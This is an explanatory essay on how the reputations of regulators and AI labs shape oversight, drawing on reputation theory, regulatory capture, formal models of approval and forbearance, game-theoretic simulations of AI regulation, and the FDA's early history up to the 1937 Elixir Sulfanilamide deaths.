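# How the reputations of regulators and labs shape the design of AI oversight

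## What reputation, trust and oversight mean here

AI oversight is the set of arrangements through which governments, and sometimes private bodies, check what AI developers do. Legislation usually leaves open how hard a regulator presses a firm, how much the firm tells the regulator, and whether ministers and judges back the regulator in a dispute. These depend partly on what people believe about the organisations involved, and political scientists call such beliefs reputation.

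Suppose two regulators have the same legal power to demand test results before a firm releases a new AI model. Scientists, legislators and the press consider one of them expert and honest, so when it delays a release, the firm complies and the legislature lets the decision stand. They consider the other slow and politically pliable. When it orders the same delay, the firm sues, and legislators hold a hostile hearing and perhaps introduce a bill to cut its budget. Reputation can affect firms in a similar way. If two frontier labs (companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models) build equally capable models, a regulator might only read one lab's safety report but send inspectors to the other.

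### Reputation and its audiences

*Reputation and Public Administration* (Carpenter and Krause, 2012) defines an organisation's reputation as the beliefs that several audiences hold about its capacities, intentions, history and mission. An audience is any group whose beliefs matter to the organisation, such as legislators, courts, scientists, firms, the press or the public. By this definition, no agency has a single reputation, because each audience sees something different. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, developed much of the theory from the history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is still its standard example.

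The beliefs fall into four categories, which Rimkutė (2022) describes at length in *Reputation and bureaucratic politics*. The US Commerce Department's unit for testing AI models, called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026, offers an example of each.

- Technical reputation concerns expertise and sound method. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISSI, announced a draft on how to measure "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from AI help. Specialists will judge the unit by whether the method holds up.
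- Performative reputation concerns whether a body gets its job done, and with enough vigour that industry takes notice. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, warned that the capacity to check AI systems was falling behind their abilities. He set up the unit under an earlier name and now runs an AI company.
- Procedural reputation concerns whether a body reaches its decisions by a fair and lawful route. ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the unit's staff were reporting to the White House, which raised doubts about their independence.
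- Moral reputation concerns whether a body protects people and deals with them openly. According to ABC News, the unit had also stopped publishing its research, so the public can no longer read what it learns.

An agency can rarely do well on all four at once. Rigorous work takes time, and slowness looks like poor performance. If a testing body finds a dangerous weakness in a model before release and publishes at once, it warns the public, and researchers and journalists will probably applaud. The lab will complain that it had no chance to reply or fix the fault. Where testing depends on the lab's consent, as it does for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the lab may also withhold its next model from testing. Waiting until the lab is ready would please the lab but anger everyone else once they learned of the delay.

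European regulators faced a real case of this in the dispute over glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller. When critics attacked the scientific assessment in 2017, the director of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) publicly called their claims part of "an orchestrated campaign". Officials at the EU's chemicals agency answered questions at unusual length and published far more than usual on their website, which they admitted to Rimkutė went beyond their ordinary legal duties. Studies she reviews suggest that agencies respond most readily to attacks on their weak spots. Researchers still know little about how agencies rank competing demands from different audiences.

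Overman, Busuioc and Wood (2020), in *A Multidimensional Reputation Barometer for Public Agencies*, surveyed 2,100 stakeholders of the same chemicals agency and found that only those in direct contact with it could judge the four facets independently. Everyone else probably forms one overall impression of an agency, so a single scandal can affect how they see all four.

### Trust, trustworthiness and legal authority

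Reputation is a belief about another party, and trust is acting on that belief by relying on the party without checking everything it does. A good reputation does not always lead to trust. A legislator may think a lab is brilliant and still refuse to take its word, because the lab would lose a lot of money by delaying a release.

Whether a party deserves trust is a separate question from whether people trust it, and the philosopher Onora O'Neill has spent much of her career insisting on the difference. "Trustworthiness is more important than trust," she told an interviewer in the Holberg Prize's *What ought we do?*. Trust is easy to measure. In her lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill cites a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists. These figures measure attitudes and are no evidence of how honest doctors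 or journalists are. Trustworthiness is much harder to establish, because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. Investors trusted Bernard Madoff with billions, while some parents mistrusted a measles vaccine that was far safer than the disease. A poll that ranked AI labs by public trust would likewise not show which labs deserve it.

O'Neill argues that people instead need evidence about a particular party's honesty, reliability, competence and motives. Audits can supply it to those who cannot check for themselves, and can also give the audited firm a reason to behave well, but they can fail at both. She points out that trust fell in the polls during two or three decades of ever stricter accountability, and she suspects that one cause is a flood of reports that outsiders cannot use. She acknowledges that hardly anyone has investigated whether the two trends are linked. The distinction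 has reached the AI debate too. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, warned against accepting high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

Legal authority, by contrast, is what a statute permits an agency to do, and it stays the same when opinion shifts, until a legislature amends the statute. Reputation can give an agency power well beyond its legal authority. One example is Carpenter's history of the US Post Office, which *Reputation‐Sourced Authority and the Prospect of Unchecked Bureaucratic Power* (Bertelli and Busuioc, 2020) retells. By the early twentieth century the department had admirers in both parties, and national politicians could not break up that coalition. Agencies of this kind started programmes that elected officials had neither imagined nor, at first,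 wanted. Politicians had formal control over these agencies but in practice had to bargain with them.

Scholars use the term "reputational capital" for the stock of good reputation that an agency builds through its conduct and uses up through unpopular or mistaken decisions. For example, a testing body adds to this stock when its warnings prove right and uses some of it when it blocks a popular product or has to retract a finding.

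Some experimental evidence suggests that a bad record lowers an agency's legitimacy in citizens' eyes more than a good record raises it. In *Citizens' perceptions of the legitimacy of independent agencies*, Rimkutė and Mazepus (2025) gave 1,476 Dutch citizens one of six short texts about EFSA's glyphosate assessment. The texts described a good record, a bad record or none, and half also described the agency's scientific method. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, whether the process was reasonable, whether they accepted the recommendation and whether they trusted the agency. The average rating was 4.38 with no record and 3.23 with a bad one. A good record raised it only to 4.51, a gain that was not statistically significant. Describing the scientific method raised the average from 3.69 to 4.40, and it helped most when the record was bad.

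So a scandal may hurt an agency more than praise helps it, and visible expertise reduces the damage. The result has limits. Two thirds of the participants did not consider themselves very familiar with EFSA, and the researchers left technical reputation out of the good and bad records to test expertise separately. A citizen's rating after reading one text also differs from a legislature's decision to hand over power.

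### Standing, delegation and capture

A company's standing is its reputation with a regulator or lawmaker for care, honesty and competence. It matters most when the regulator can see little of what the company does, which is often the case in AI. Government bodies such as UK AISI test models, so the Federation of American Scientists overstated the problem in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) when it complained that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors the companies pick. But an official who relies mainly on a company's own results is largely deciding whether to believe the company.

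A good reputation also makes delegation look safe. Delegation here means a regulator letting a firm or an industry body carry out checks on its behalf. Political scientists also use the word for a legislature's grant of power to an agency. The regulator needs fewer staff and can draw on expertise it lacks, but it loses its direct view of the product.

Critics of such arrangements soon reach for the word capture, meaning regulation that serves the regulated industry rather than the public. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that people use it much too freely. Under their definition the industry must have pushed regulation away from the public interest, consistently or repeatedly, by its own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture therefore has three things to show:

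1. an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn;
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

They admit that their standard is strict enough to miss some real cases. They separate strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regime, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common, and think the remedy is to repair the regulation rather than abolish it.

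In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the Commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision itself was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of regulatory capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted it.

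A regulator that treats a reputable firm lightly is therefore not necessarily captured. If it has forty inspectors and good grounds to think the firm is careful, it serves the public by sending them to other firms. Light treatment becomes a problem when those grounds are poor, or when the firm has worked to appear careful without being so.

### The forms of oversight, and their strength

The form of oversight is the instrument a government uses. The forms can be roughly ranked, with each higher form usually leaving less of the decision to the firm.

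| Form | How it works | Whose word outsiders rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | A lab promises to test or report, and no law makes it keep the promise | The lab's |
| Disclosure | The law makes a lab publish or file safety plans, test results or incidents | The lab's, with a penalty for falsehood |
| Audit | An outside body examines the lab's claims | The auditor's, and that of whoever chose the auditor |
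| Delegated checking | The lab or an industry body does the official checks under a regulator's supervision | The lab's, so far as the supervisor can correct it |
| Liability | Courts make the lab pay for harm | The court's, after the event |
| Approval before release | The lab tests its product, and the regulator decides from the results whether it may be sold | The regulator's |

Liability doesn't fit neatly on the ladder, because it works through fear of a later court judgment and needs no regulator. The top rung is the FDA's regime for new drugs, which scholars call approval regulation. Even there, the firm runs the tests, so its honesty still matters.

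Strength is how much a regulator can demand, see, forbid and punish, and it does not always rise with the ladder. A disclosure law with large fines and staff able to spot a false report may constrain a lab more than an approval office that approves every application. The federal commission overseeing Olney's railroads sounded formidable, but he valued it because it was weak. Current AI oversight bodies differ in both strength and position on the ladder. UK AISI tests frontier models through agreements with labs, while the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has statutory powers.

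### Two claims about reputation and power

These terms make two claims precise enough to test. The agency claim is that a regulator gets more power, and more freedom to use it, when its audiences believe it is competent and honest. The firm claim is that a firm gets lighter rules, or a role in writing them, when lawmakers and its regulators believe it is careful.

Both claims are plausible, but evidence can fit them even when they are wrong. A powerful agency can hire better scientists and win bigger cases, so its reputation may be the result of its power. A firm may face light rules because it lobbies well, because the regulator has too few staff, or because nobody in the legislature understands the product. Carpenter and Moss urge the same caution about capture, since an outcome that fits an explanation does not show that the explanation is right. Good evidence that reputation gives an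 agency power would show that beliefs about the agency changed before its power did. Good evidence that reputation earns a firm lighter rules would show a regulator treating two firms differently when they pose similar risks, have similar political weight, and differ mainly in what the regulator thinks of them.

### Does reputation escape democratic control?

If the agency claim is true, a strong reputation can make an agency harder to control. Bertelli and Busuioc call the power that an agency draws from its audiences reputation-sourced authority, and they argue that it weakens elected politicians' ability both to set procedures for officials in advance and to monitor and punish them afterwards. An admired agency can rally its supporters against either kind of control, and a politician who attacks it risks blame and has little to gain. Legislators also tend to investigate only when somebody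 complains, which political scientists call fire-alarm oversight, and an agency's admirers seldom complain. The agencies with the most power may therefore get the least scrutiny, and a gap between an agency's image and its real ability can go unnoticed for years.

Bertelli and Busuioc's main case is the Financial Services Authority, formerly the UK's banking regulator. Before the financial crisis, ministers, bankers and foreign regulators admired its "light touch". The crisis exposed risks that the regulator had badly underestimated, and the government abolished it. They also cite the political scientist Susan Moffitt, who found that the FDA was less likely to face a congressional hearing over drugs it had put before public advisory committees, although these were the riskiest drugs and the most likely to cause trouble later. That pattern also has an innocent explanation, since legislators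 may reasonably ask fewer questions about a decision that an agency made in the open.

The usual reply is that reputation restrains agencies as much as it frees them, because an agency that depends on the good opinion of many groups cannot simply do as it likes. Tucker (2017), a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, describes reputation as a harness in the subtitle of his commentary *Reputation and Accountability*. Bertelli and Busuioc accept that audiences discipline agencies, but object that nobody elected those audiences. They argue that this discipline serves democracy only when the audiences resemble the public at large.

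Another reply is that an agency's work sometimes needs protection from politicians. Research on US government economic forecasts, which Rimkutė reviews, suggests that stable agencies with a reputation for competence tend to resist political pressure, while less stable ones are more likely to change their technical work to suit it. For an AI testing unit that answers to the White House and has no permanent head, giving in to pressure looks like a much more immediate danger than excessive independence. Bertelli and Busuioc do not measure how often admired agencies escape scrutiny, or whether the public is worse off when they do, so the size of the problem they describe is unknown.

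Their point about audiences is harder to dismiss for AI. If the finding of Overman and colleagues carries over, the people best able to judge an AI testing body are those who deal with it directly, and the staff of the labs whose models it tests are prominent among them. A body that owed its good reputation mainly to lab staff would be respected by the audience least like the general public.

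## What formal models predict

A formal model is a mathematical derivation of how regulators, firms and the public would behave, given assumptions about what they want and know. It cannot prove that anyone really behaves that way. Models are useful because they show what must be true for each claim about reputation to hold. Several also predict behaviour that looks like favouritism or timidity without assuming either.

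### A regulator that waits

*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) models a drug regulator that cares about its reputation for keeping people safe and has to decide when to approve a new drug.

1. A firm submits a drug that harms patients at some rate μ, which the regulator does not know. From other drugs it expects an average rate m, with variance s around it.
2. Test results come in over time. The harm seen by time t is X(t) = μt + σz(t), which is the true rate multiplied by time, plus random noise.
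3. The regulator revises its estimate by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. The estimate is a weighted average of m and the rate of harm seen so far, and the weight moves towards the data as testing goes on. The regulator's remaining uncertainty is S(t) = 1/(1/s + t/σ²), which shrinks towards zero.
4. Approval brings the regulator a political payoff A. It is larger when a disease has many sufferers, when they have organised allies, and when no other drug helps them. Approval also costs the regulator reputation in proportion to μ.
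5. At each moment the regulator either approves the drug or waits for more results. It discounts later payoffs at a rate δ, so waiting has a cost.

If the regulator had to make a final decision immediately, it would approve any drug whose estimated danger was below δA. Because it can wait, it sets a stricter limit of δA − (S(t)²/2σ²)F″. Here F is the value of keeping the decision open. Its curvature, F″, reflects how much new results could still change the decision. As results accumulate, S(t) shrinks and the limit rises towards δA.

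In Carpenter's model, the regulator cannot recall a drug. Real agencies can, but he argues that a recall does not restore their reputation, because everyone then knows the approval was a mistake.

Carpenter assumes the regulator is risk-neutral, meaning that it does not mind uncertainty for its own sake. It waits only because more results are worth having. Very quick approvals are rare, and some drugs are never approved, although the regulator never formally rejects any. A larger A shortens the wait, as when AIDS activists pressed the FDA for faster reviews.

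Since A depends on unmet need, early applicants also have an advantage. Patients who already have a drug stop lobbying for another, so the first drug for a disease usually gets the quickest review, sometimes even when later ones are better. Carpenter suggests that alcohol licensing might work the same way. If a town's residents want both Italian restaurants and a microbrewery, the first microbrewery to apply should get a licence more easily than the tenth Italian restaurant.

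### Being known and being well thought of

Carpenter then lets firms differ in how dangerous their products tend to be. The regulator uses a firm's past submissions to estimate how dangerous its products are on average, and each submission makes the regulator more certain of that estimate. Greater certainty lowers S(t), which relaxes the limit, so a firm with many past submissions can expect faster approval than an equally safe newcomer.

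A firm whose safety record is only somewhat worse than average can beat an unknown firm whose drug has identical test results if approval comes early in the review, before the data outweigh the regulator's initial beliefs.

This complicates the claim that a firm gets lighter treatment because the regulator thinks it is careful, since the regulator may simply know the firm better. Someone looking for regulatory capture would see large, old firms getting quick decisions and suspect favouritism, though nobody in the model has political influence.

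The result assumes that the regulator has a perfect memory. Carpenter concedes that real officials leave and take their knowledge of firms with them. He conjectures that firms with a strong public reputation suffer less from this turnover, because new officials can rely on what everyone else believes. If he is right, a young AI testing body with high staff turnover would depend heavily on the labs' public image. He also warns that familiarity may not help if officials let their first impression of a firm colour their later judgments.

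### Visible mistakes and invisible delays

A much simpler calculation, with illustrative numbers, shows how reputational losses change a decision. A regulator must decide whether to let a developer release a product. Let p be the probability the regulator assigns, based on the developer's reputation, to the developer being careful and the product safe. Releasing a safe product brings a benefit B, and releasing an unsafe one does harm H. The regulator also loses R in reputation if it approves an unsafe product, and D if it holds up a safe one.

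Approval is then worth pB − (1−p)(H+R) on average, and refusal is worth −pD. The regulator should approve if

p(B+D) > (1−p)(H+R).

| Benefit B | Harm H | Loss from a bad approval R | Loss from a delay D | Lowest p for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.909 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.952 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 0.909 |

The top row gives the threshold the public would want, since it counts only benefit and harm. Fear of blame for a bad approval (R) makes the regulator too strict, and blame for delay (D) corrects this. A small D is enough to cancel a large R because the products in dispute are very probably safe, so the regulator would incur D far more often than R.

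In practice D is often close to zero. People harmed by an approved product can usually find out what harmed them, while people who would have benefited from a delayed one rarely know that it existed. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) gives an example of each kind of error. After Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, an epidemiologist at the FDA attributed between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths to its use in place of similar drugs. Critics also blamed the FDA for the late arrival of heart drugs called beta-blockers, and one estimated that the delay cost over 10,000 lives a year. Carpenter and Ting found no rigorous statistics behind that figure and no attempt to replicate it. They left wrongful rejections out of their own statistical analysis, partly because drugs that every country had wrongly rejected would be almost impossible to identify. If researchers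 cannot count these errors, voters are unlikely to punish regulators for them.

The developer's standing enters through p. A developer at p = 0.93 gets approval from a regulator with a threshold of 0.909 and a refusal from one with a threshold of 0.952. Now suppose it breaks a public safety promise. Let careful developers break such a promise with probability 0.05 and careless ones with probability 0.40. By Bayes' rule the new belief is

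(0.93 × 0.05) / (0.93 × 0.05 + 0.07 × 0.40) ≈ 0.62,

which is below both thresholds. Recovery is slow. The broken promise divides the odds that the developer is careful by eight, and each kept promise multiplies them by only about 1.6, so the developer must keep five in a row to get back to 0.93.

These results depend on the two probabilities. If careful developers broke such promises 30% of the time, because plans change in a young industry, the same event would lower p only to about 0.91. AI labs have broken or withdrawn some of their safety promises, and much of the disagreement over what that proves is about how often a careful lab would do the same.

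### Firms that know more than the regulator

In Carpenter's model, drugs arrive at a steady rate and no firm holds one back. Real firms choose what to submit, and they know things that the regulator does not. Carpenter and Ting model this as a game. A firm privately knows whether its product has good or poor prospects. It can run up to two tests, which cost money and have public results. After each result, it can submit the product, withdraw it, or test again if it has a test left. The regulator then accepts or rejects any product submitted. Both sides prefer good products, but the regulator has a higher standard.

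In an illustrative example that satisfies the model's conditions, a product's quality is its chance of passing a test, and the regulator wants an expected quality of at least 0.35. Products with good prospects start with an expected quality of 0.33, and those with poor prospects start at 0.17. Passing one test raises these to 0.43 and 0.29, so the regulator would like to accept the first kind and reject the second, but it cannot tell them apart. If one product in five has good prospects, the average expected quality after one pass is 0.33, which is below 0.35, so the regulator cannot accept them all.

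In one equilibrium of Carpenter and Ting's model, where no player gains by changing strategy alone, firms with good prospects submit after a single pass. Firms with poor prospects do so about 61% of the time and otherwise test again. The regulator rejects some submissions at random, just often enough to keep the weaker firms from all submitting early. If submitting costs 0.15 and a test costs 0.005, it rejects about 27%. About 55% of these early submissions come from the weaker firms, and their average quality is exactly 0.35.

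The regulator therefore makes both kinds of error, however skilled it is. It can deter firms from submitting the worst products, but products just below its standard still get through. If it became so strict that firms submitted only good products, it would have no reason to review them carefully, and firms would start submitting bad ones again.

Large firms can test more cheaply than small ones, so they have more reason to test a doubtful product again before submitting it. The regulator can therefore reject fewer of their early submissions and still discourage weak ones, which leads it to approve more of their bad products. The pattern reverses after long testing. A small firm that has paid for many tests has shown confidence in its product, while a regulator may wonder why a large firm did not submit sooner.

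Carpenter and Ting checked this against FDA decisions, counting an approval as bad if, for example, a rich country later withdrew the drug. As Carpenter and Ting expected, among large firms with long development times, more experienced firms had fewer bad approvals. Their evidence for the opposite pattern after short testing was weaker. In one of their two data sets, that pattern was statistically significant only in a group of 18 drugs.

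In AI, a regulator can learn from when a lab decides to come forward. It could infer more from the same results if it knew how long the lab had tested the model and what further testing would have cost.

### Demand for regulation where nobody trusts the regulator

In the models so far, the regulator has its powers from the start. According to the agency claim, such powers come from a good reputation. In *Regulation and Distrust* (2010), Aghion, Algan and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that a good reputation is necessary. They wanted to explain why people in countries with corrupt governments so often want more government control.

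In their model, people grow up either honest or dishonest and may then start a business. A dishonest owner harms everyone else by an amount e, for example through pollution or shoddy goods. People vote on whether to require a permit. Officials come from the same population and cannot tell which applicants are honest. Honest officials refuse all applicants for fear of the harm. Dishonest officials approve anyone who pays a bribe. Only dishonest owners are willing to pay one, and only the more productive half of them find it worthwhile.

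Let α be the share of honest people. Leaving out a tiny bonus the model gives honest owners, society gets ½ − (1−α)e without permits and ½(1−α)²(¾ − e) with them. With e = 2, for example, if half the people are honest, society gets −0.50 without permits and −0.16 with them, so it prefers corrupt regulation to none. If 90% are honest, it gets 0.30 without permits and slightly less than zero with them. The preference switches when about 73% are honest.

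In the model, regulation helps a low-trust society only by keeping most businesses out, including honest ones. It also makes things worse over time, because people who grow up dishonest do better in a society that runs on bribes. The model therefore has two stable outcomes, a society of honest people with no regulation and a society of dishonest people with a lot of it.

Aghion and colleagues found that distrust of other people accounts for about a third of the variation across 57 countries in how many steps the law requires to open a business. Individuals who distrust companies or civil servants are also more likely to think competition is harmful. The correlation between distrust and regulation breaks down among poor countries, where several former socialist states combine high distrust with light regulation. The researchers suggest that these countries had not yet settled into either stable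 outcome. Their figures concern business permits and labour law, so they are only indirect evidence about safety regulation, but they show that the public can demand strict oversight while distrusting the officials who provide it.

### Hiding a failure to protect a reputation

A regulator's reputation also affects the firms it oversees, because the public relies on the regulator to screen out unsound firms. Morrison and White (2013) modeled this for banks in *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance*. In their model, a regulator licenses one bank and later another. Depositors cannot tell sound banks from unsound ones, and they do not know whether the regulator can.

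Suppose a good regulator picks a sound bank 90% of the time and a bad regulator does so 50% of the time. Sound banks fail 5% of the time and unsound banks 50%. If depositors think there is a 0.70 chance that their regulator is good, one bank failure cuts that probability to about 0.45. If they only use banks when the probability is above 0.50, a second bank with the same regulator gets no deposits, even though it has no other link to the first. Morrison and White show that depositors give up on banks too soon from society's point of view, because they receive only part of the value that banks create.

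If the regulator audits the first bank privately and finds it unsound, closing it would limit the losses but also reveal that the regulator had chosen badly. The regulator may serve society better by keeping quiet and leaving the bank open, which economists call forbearance. This makes sense only for a regulator with a moderate reputation. One with a very strong reputation can admit the mistake and keep the public's confidence, while one with a very weak reputation oversees banks that are not worth saving.

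The regulator in Morrison and White's model has no career to protect and wants the economy to produce as much as possible. They contrast it with the regulator in an earlier model by Boot and Thakor (1993), which cares about its own career and whose forbearance never serves the public. An outsider who saw a regulator go easy on a failing firm could not tell from that alone which kind it was.

When people expect regulators to keep secrets, even for good reasons, they are less willing to use banks. Morrison and White therefore recommend requiring regulators with weak reputations to be open. As evidence they cite Britain's banking crisis, in which depositors ran on Northern Rock after the Bank of England publicly announced emergency support, while HBOS and RBS received secret loans and suffered no run. Three banks are too few to rule out other explanations. An AI testing body that found a fault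 in a model it had already cleared would be similarly tempted to keep it secret, because an announcement would cast doubt on every other model it had cleared.

### Heading off the law

Firms can also try to prevent regulation before a regulator exists. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models polluting firms facing a public that could organise and lobby for a law, but only at a cost. By cutting pollution voluntarily, the firms reduce what the public would gain from a law. If a law would be worth 12 to the public and organising would cost 5, voluntary cuts worth a little over 7 are enough to stop the public from organising. The firms face weaker limits than the law would have set, and the public is slightly better off than if it had lobbied for the law. The paper also found that American firms cut their toxic releases more where conservation groups had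 more members, which it treats as a sign of a stronger threat of regulation.

Nobody in this model needs to think well of the firms. People don't campaign for regulation because the firms' voluntary cuts make it no longer worth the effort. Light rules for a self-regulating industry are therefore weak evidence that lawmakers trust it. Voluntary cuts only prevent a campaign if people can see them and count on them to last, which is harder with a lab's internal safety tests than with a factory's emissions.

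### Games about trust in AI regulation

A few recent models deal with AI directly, using evolutionary game theory, in which members of large populations copy whichever strategy has been most successful. The starting point is a game from Alalawi and colleagues (2024) in which users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. Enforcement costs money, and regulators gain when people adopt AI, for instance through taxes on sales.

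*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) reused the payoffs and included values for cheap enforcement.

| Whom users trust | Regulator | Safe developer earns | Unsafe developer earns | Regulator earns from a safe developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Strict | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Everyone | Lax | 3.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Only those under a strict regulator | Strict | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
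| Only those under a strict regulator | Lax | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the bottom row users adopt nothing, because the regulator is lax.

If users trust everyone, a regulator does better by being lax with safe developers, and developers then do better by cutting corners. In the original game, users usually ended up trusting while developers and regulators neglected safety. If users adopt AI only under a strict regulator, laxity earns the regulator nothing, so it enforces the rules and developers comply. This works only while the cost of enforcement is low enough. Buscemi and colleagues also tried an enforcement cost of 5, at which a strict regulator overseeing safe developers loses 1 and would do better to stop enforcing the rules.

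The argument supports the idea that reputation disciplines regulators, but it assumes that users know exactly how strict the regulator is. In *Media and responsible AI governance*, Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) addressed this by adding commentators, such as journalists, who advise users. A commentator can either investigate, at a cost, or guess. When users follow the advice, the model's payoffs make investigating worthwhile only if its cost is less than the chance of guessing wrong multiplied by the sum of the lost reward and the penalty for an error. They conclude that good commentary can act as "soft" regulation where formal regulation is missing, provided that somebody manages its costs and incentives.

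Buscemi and colleagues also replaced the mathematical players with AI agents running on GPT-4o or Mistral Large, and told each agent its role and payoffs. In single games where users could condition their trust on the regulator's reputation, the GPT-4o agents became more trusting and compliant. The Mistral agents became less so, with users refusing to adopt AI and developers and regulators neglecting safety. Over ten rounds, cooperation declined among GPT-4o developers and regulators, but dipped and then recovered among Mistral agents.

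Such simulations cannot show how real users or regulators would behave. The two AI models disagreed on the central question, and the authors compare switching models to using a different sample of people in an experiment. They suspect that the agents responded to attitudes absorbed from their training data as well as to the payoffs, but could not check this. Each agent also represented a whole population, and the simulations left out lobbying and competition between labs.

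### Where the models conflict

Carpenter argues that a good reputation wins an agency authority and discretion from politicians. Aghion and colleagues find that people want regulation even where they think officials are corrupt. Both could be right if distrust produces more rules but leaves officials less freedom in applying them. Cases where trust in a regulator fell while trust in its industry held steady would help test the two accounts. Carpenter's claim would gain support if the legislature then cut the regulator's powers, and would lose support if it granted new powers with wide discretion. Detailed rules that left officials little choice would fit both accounts.

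The models also differ on whether regulation builds or erodes trust. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, regulation discourages honesty. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) examines whether approval regulation affects consumers' initial confidence in products. Surveys of the same public before and after an approval regime began, with a similar unregulated product for comparison, would help settle this.

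In Carpenter's model, concern for reputation makes a regulator strict before approval, and in Morrison and White's it makes a regulator lenient afterwards. In the AI games, it makes a regulator enforce the rules whenever users are watching. One could compare how long an agency takes to act on evidence of harm from a product it approved and from a similar product that reached the market without its approval. A longer delay for the product it had approved would suggest that the agency was protecting its reputation.

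Carpenter's familiarity effect, standing and capture could each explain lenient treatment. Comparing firms with equally long histories but different safety records would show whether standing matters. If large firms still got quicker decisions after researchers controlled for past submissions and safety records, capture would become more plausible.

A firm's good conduct might prevent regulation because lawmakers come to trust the firm, or because a campaign against it is no longer worthwhile. These explanations predict different responses to a lab that runs all its promised safety tests but conceals that it missed its own deadline. The deceit leaves the public as well protected as before, so in Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model nobody would have a new reason to campaign. If lawmakers still became stricter with the lab, they would be responding to its reputation.

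## How the FDA earned its power over drugs, 1906 to 1966

If a good reputation gives an agency power, people's opinion of the agency should improve before its powers grow. The FDA is the best-documented case for testing this. It began as a government laboratory that checked labels, and by the mid-1960s it could keep any new drug off the American market. Carpenter tells the story in *Reputation and Power* (2010), which draws on more than 100 archival collections, according to the *Harvard Gazette*'s *Peering into gearworks of FDA*.

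Carpenter argues that the FDA and its allies in Congress shaped how the public understood each drug disaster. Most accounts attribute the agency's growth to the disasters themselves, with Congress passing laws after people died. Carpenter's theory distinguishes three kinds of power, according to a former FDA official's review of the book in the magazine Asterisk. Directive power lets an agency order a firm to do something, such as recall a drug. Gatekeeping power lets it keep a product off the market. Conceptual power, which no statute explicitly grants, lets it define the terms and methods that everyone in the field uses, such as what counts as a proper trial.

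### Wiley's chemists and the 1906 Act

Federal drug control was a one-man operation just before the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, according to the FDA's *A Brief History of the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research*. The Act gave the work to the Department of Agriculture's Bureau of Chemistry, whose chief, Harvey Wiley, became known as the Act's father. In *Commemorating the 80th anniversary*, a lecture on the later Act of 1938, the FDA historian Suzanne Junod (2018) says Wiley expected that his chemists would find impure or mislabelled products by testing them, the bureau would explain the fault, and the makers would change their practices.

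The law let the bureau seize such products in interstate trade. It also made firms list eleven dangerous ingredients, including opium and alcohol, on drug labels, and many firms stopped using them. But it didn't let the bureau judge whether a medicine was any good. Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* recounts that the American Medical Association (AMA), the main doctors' organisation, had pressed for a federal review of drugs and failed to get it. In 1905 the AMA set up its own council, which evaluated drugs for a fee. Only drugs with its Seal of Acceptance could be advertised in the AMA's journal.

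The courts and Congress then narrowed the bureau's power further. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about Dr Johnson's Cure for Cancer, that the Act covered false statements about a drug's ingredients or identity, but not about what the drug could cure. Congress responded in 1912 by banning false claims of a cure, but only where the seller intended to defraud. In the 1930s officials tried to use that ban against Banbar, a diabetes "cure" made from milk sugar and horsetail, which some diabetics took instead of insulin. The seller produced thank-you letters from customers. Officials matched a sample of the letters with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The court still found no intent to defraud, and Banbar stayed on sale until 1938.

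So the chemists' expertise, which Junod calls impressive for its day, brought them little power over drugs for three decades. The 1906 Act is not strong evidence for the agency claim either. Law and Libecap, in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, point out that federal authority over banking, insurance, transport and competition grew greatly in the same period, even though those fields had no official like Wiley.

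### The Elixir deaths and the 1938 Act

By the early 1930s the bureau had become the FDA, and its officials wanted more power. *Part II*, the FDA's own history of the 1938 Act, lists their main demands, including a ban on false cures, control of advertising and a clear right to inspect factories. In Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, the Princeton political scientist Keith Whittington describes their publicity campaign against patent medicines, which firms sold directly to the public with large promises and little chemical information. The League of Women Voters joined the campaign. Congressional committees held hearings in 1933, 1934 and 1935, but drug makers lobbied successfully against the proposed legislation.

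In the autumn of 1937 the company Massengill began to sell Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of a new drug for infections. Nobody had tested the product, and its solvent was a poison chemically related to antifreeze. It killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. When the company's recall fell short, the FDA sent out its entire field force to collect the bottles. It had legal grounds to act only because the word "elixir" on the label wrongly implied that the product contained alcohol.

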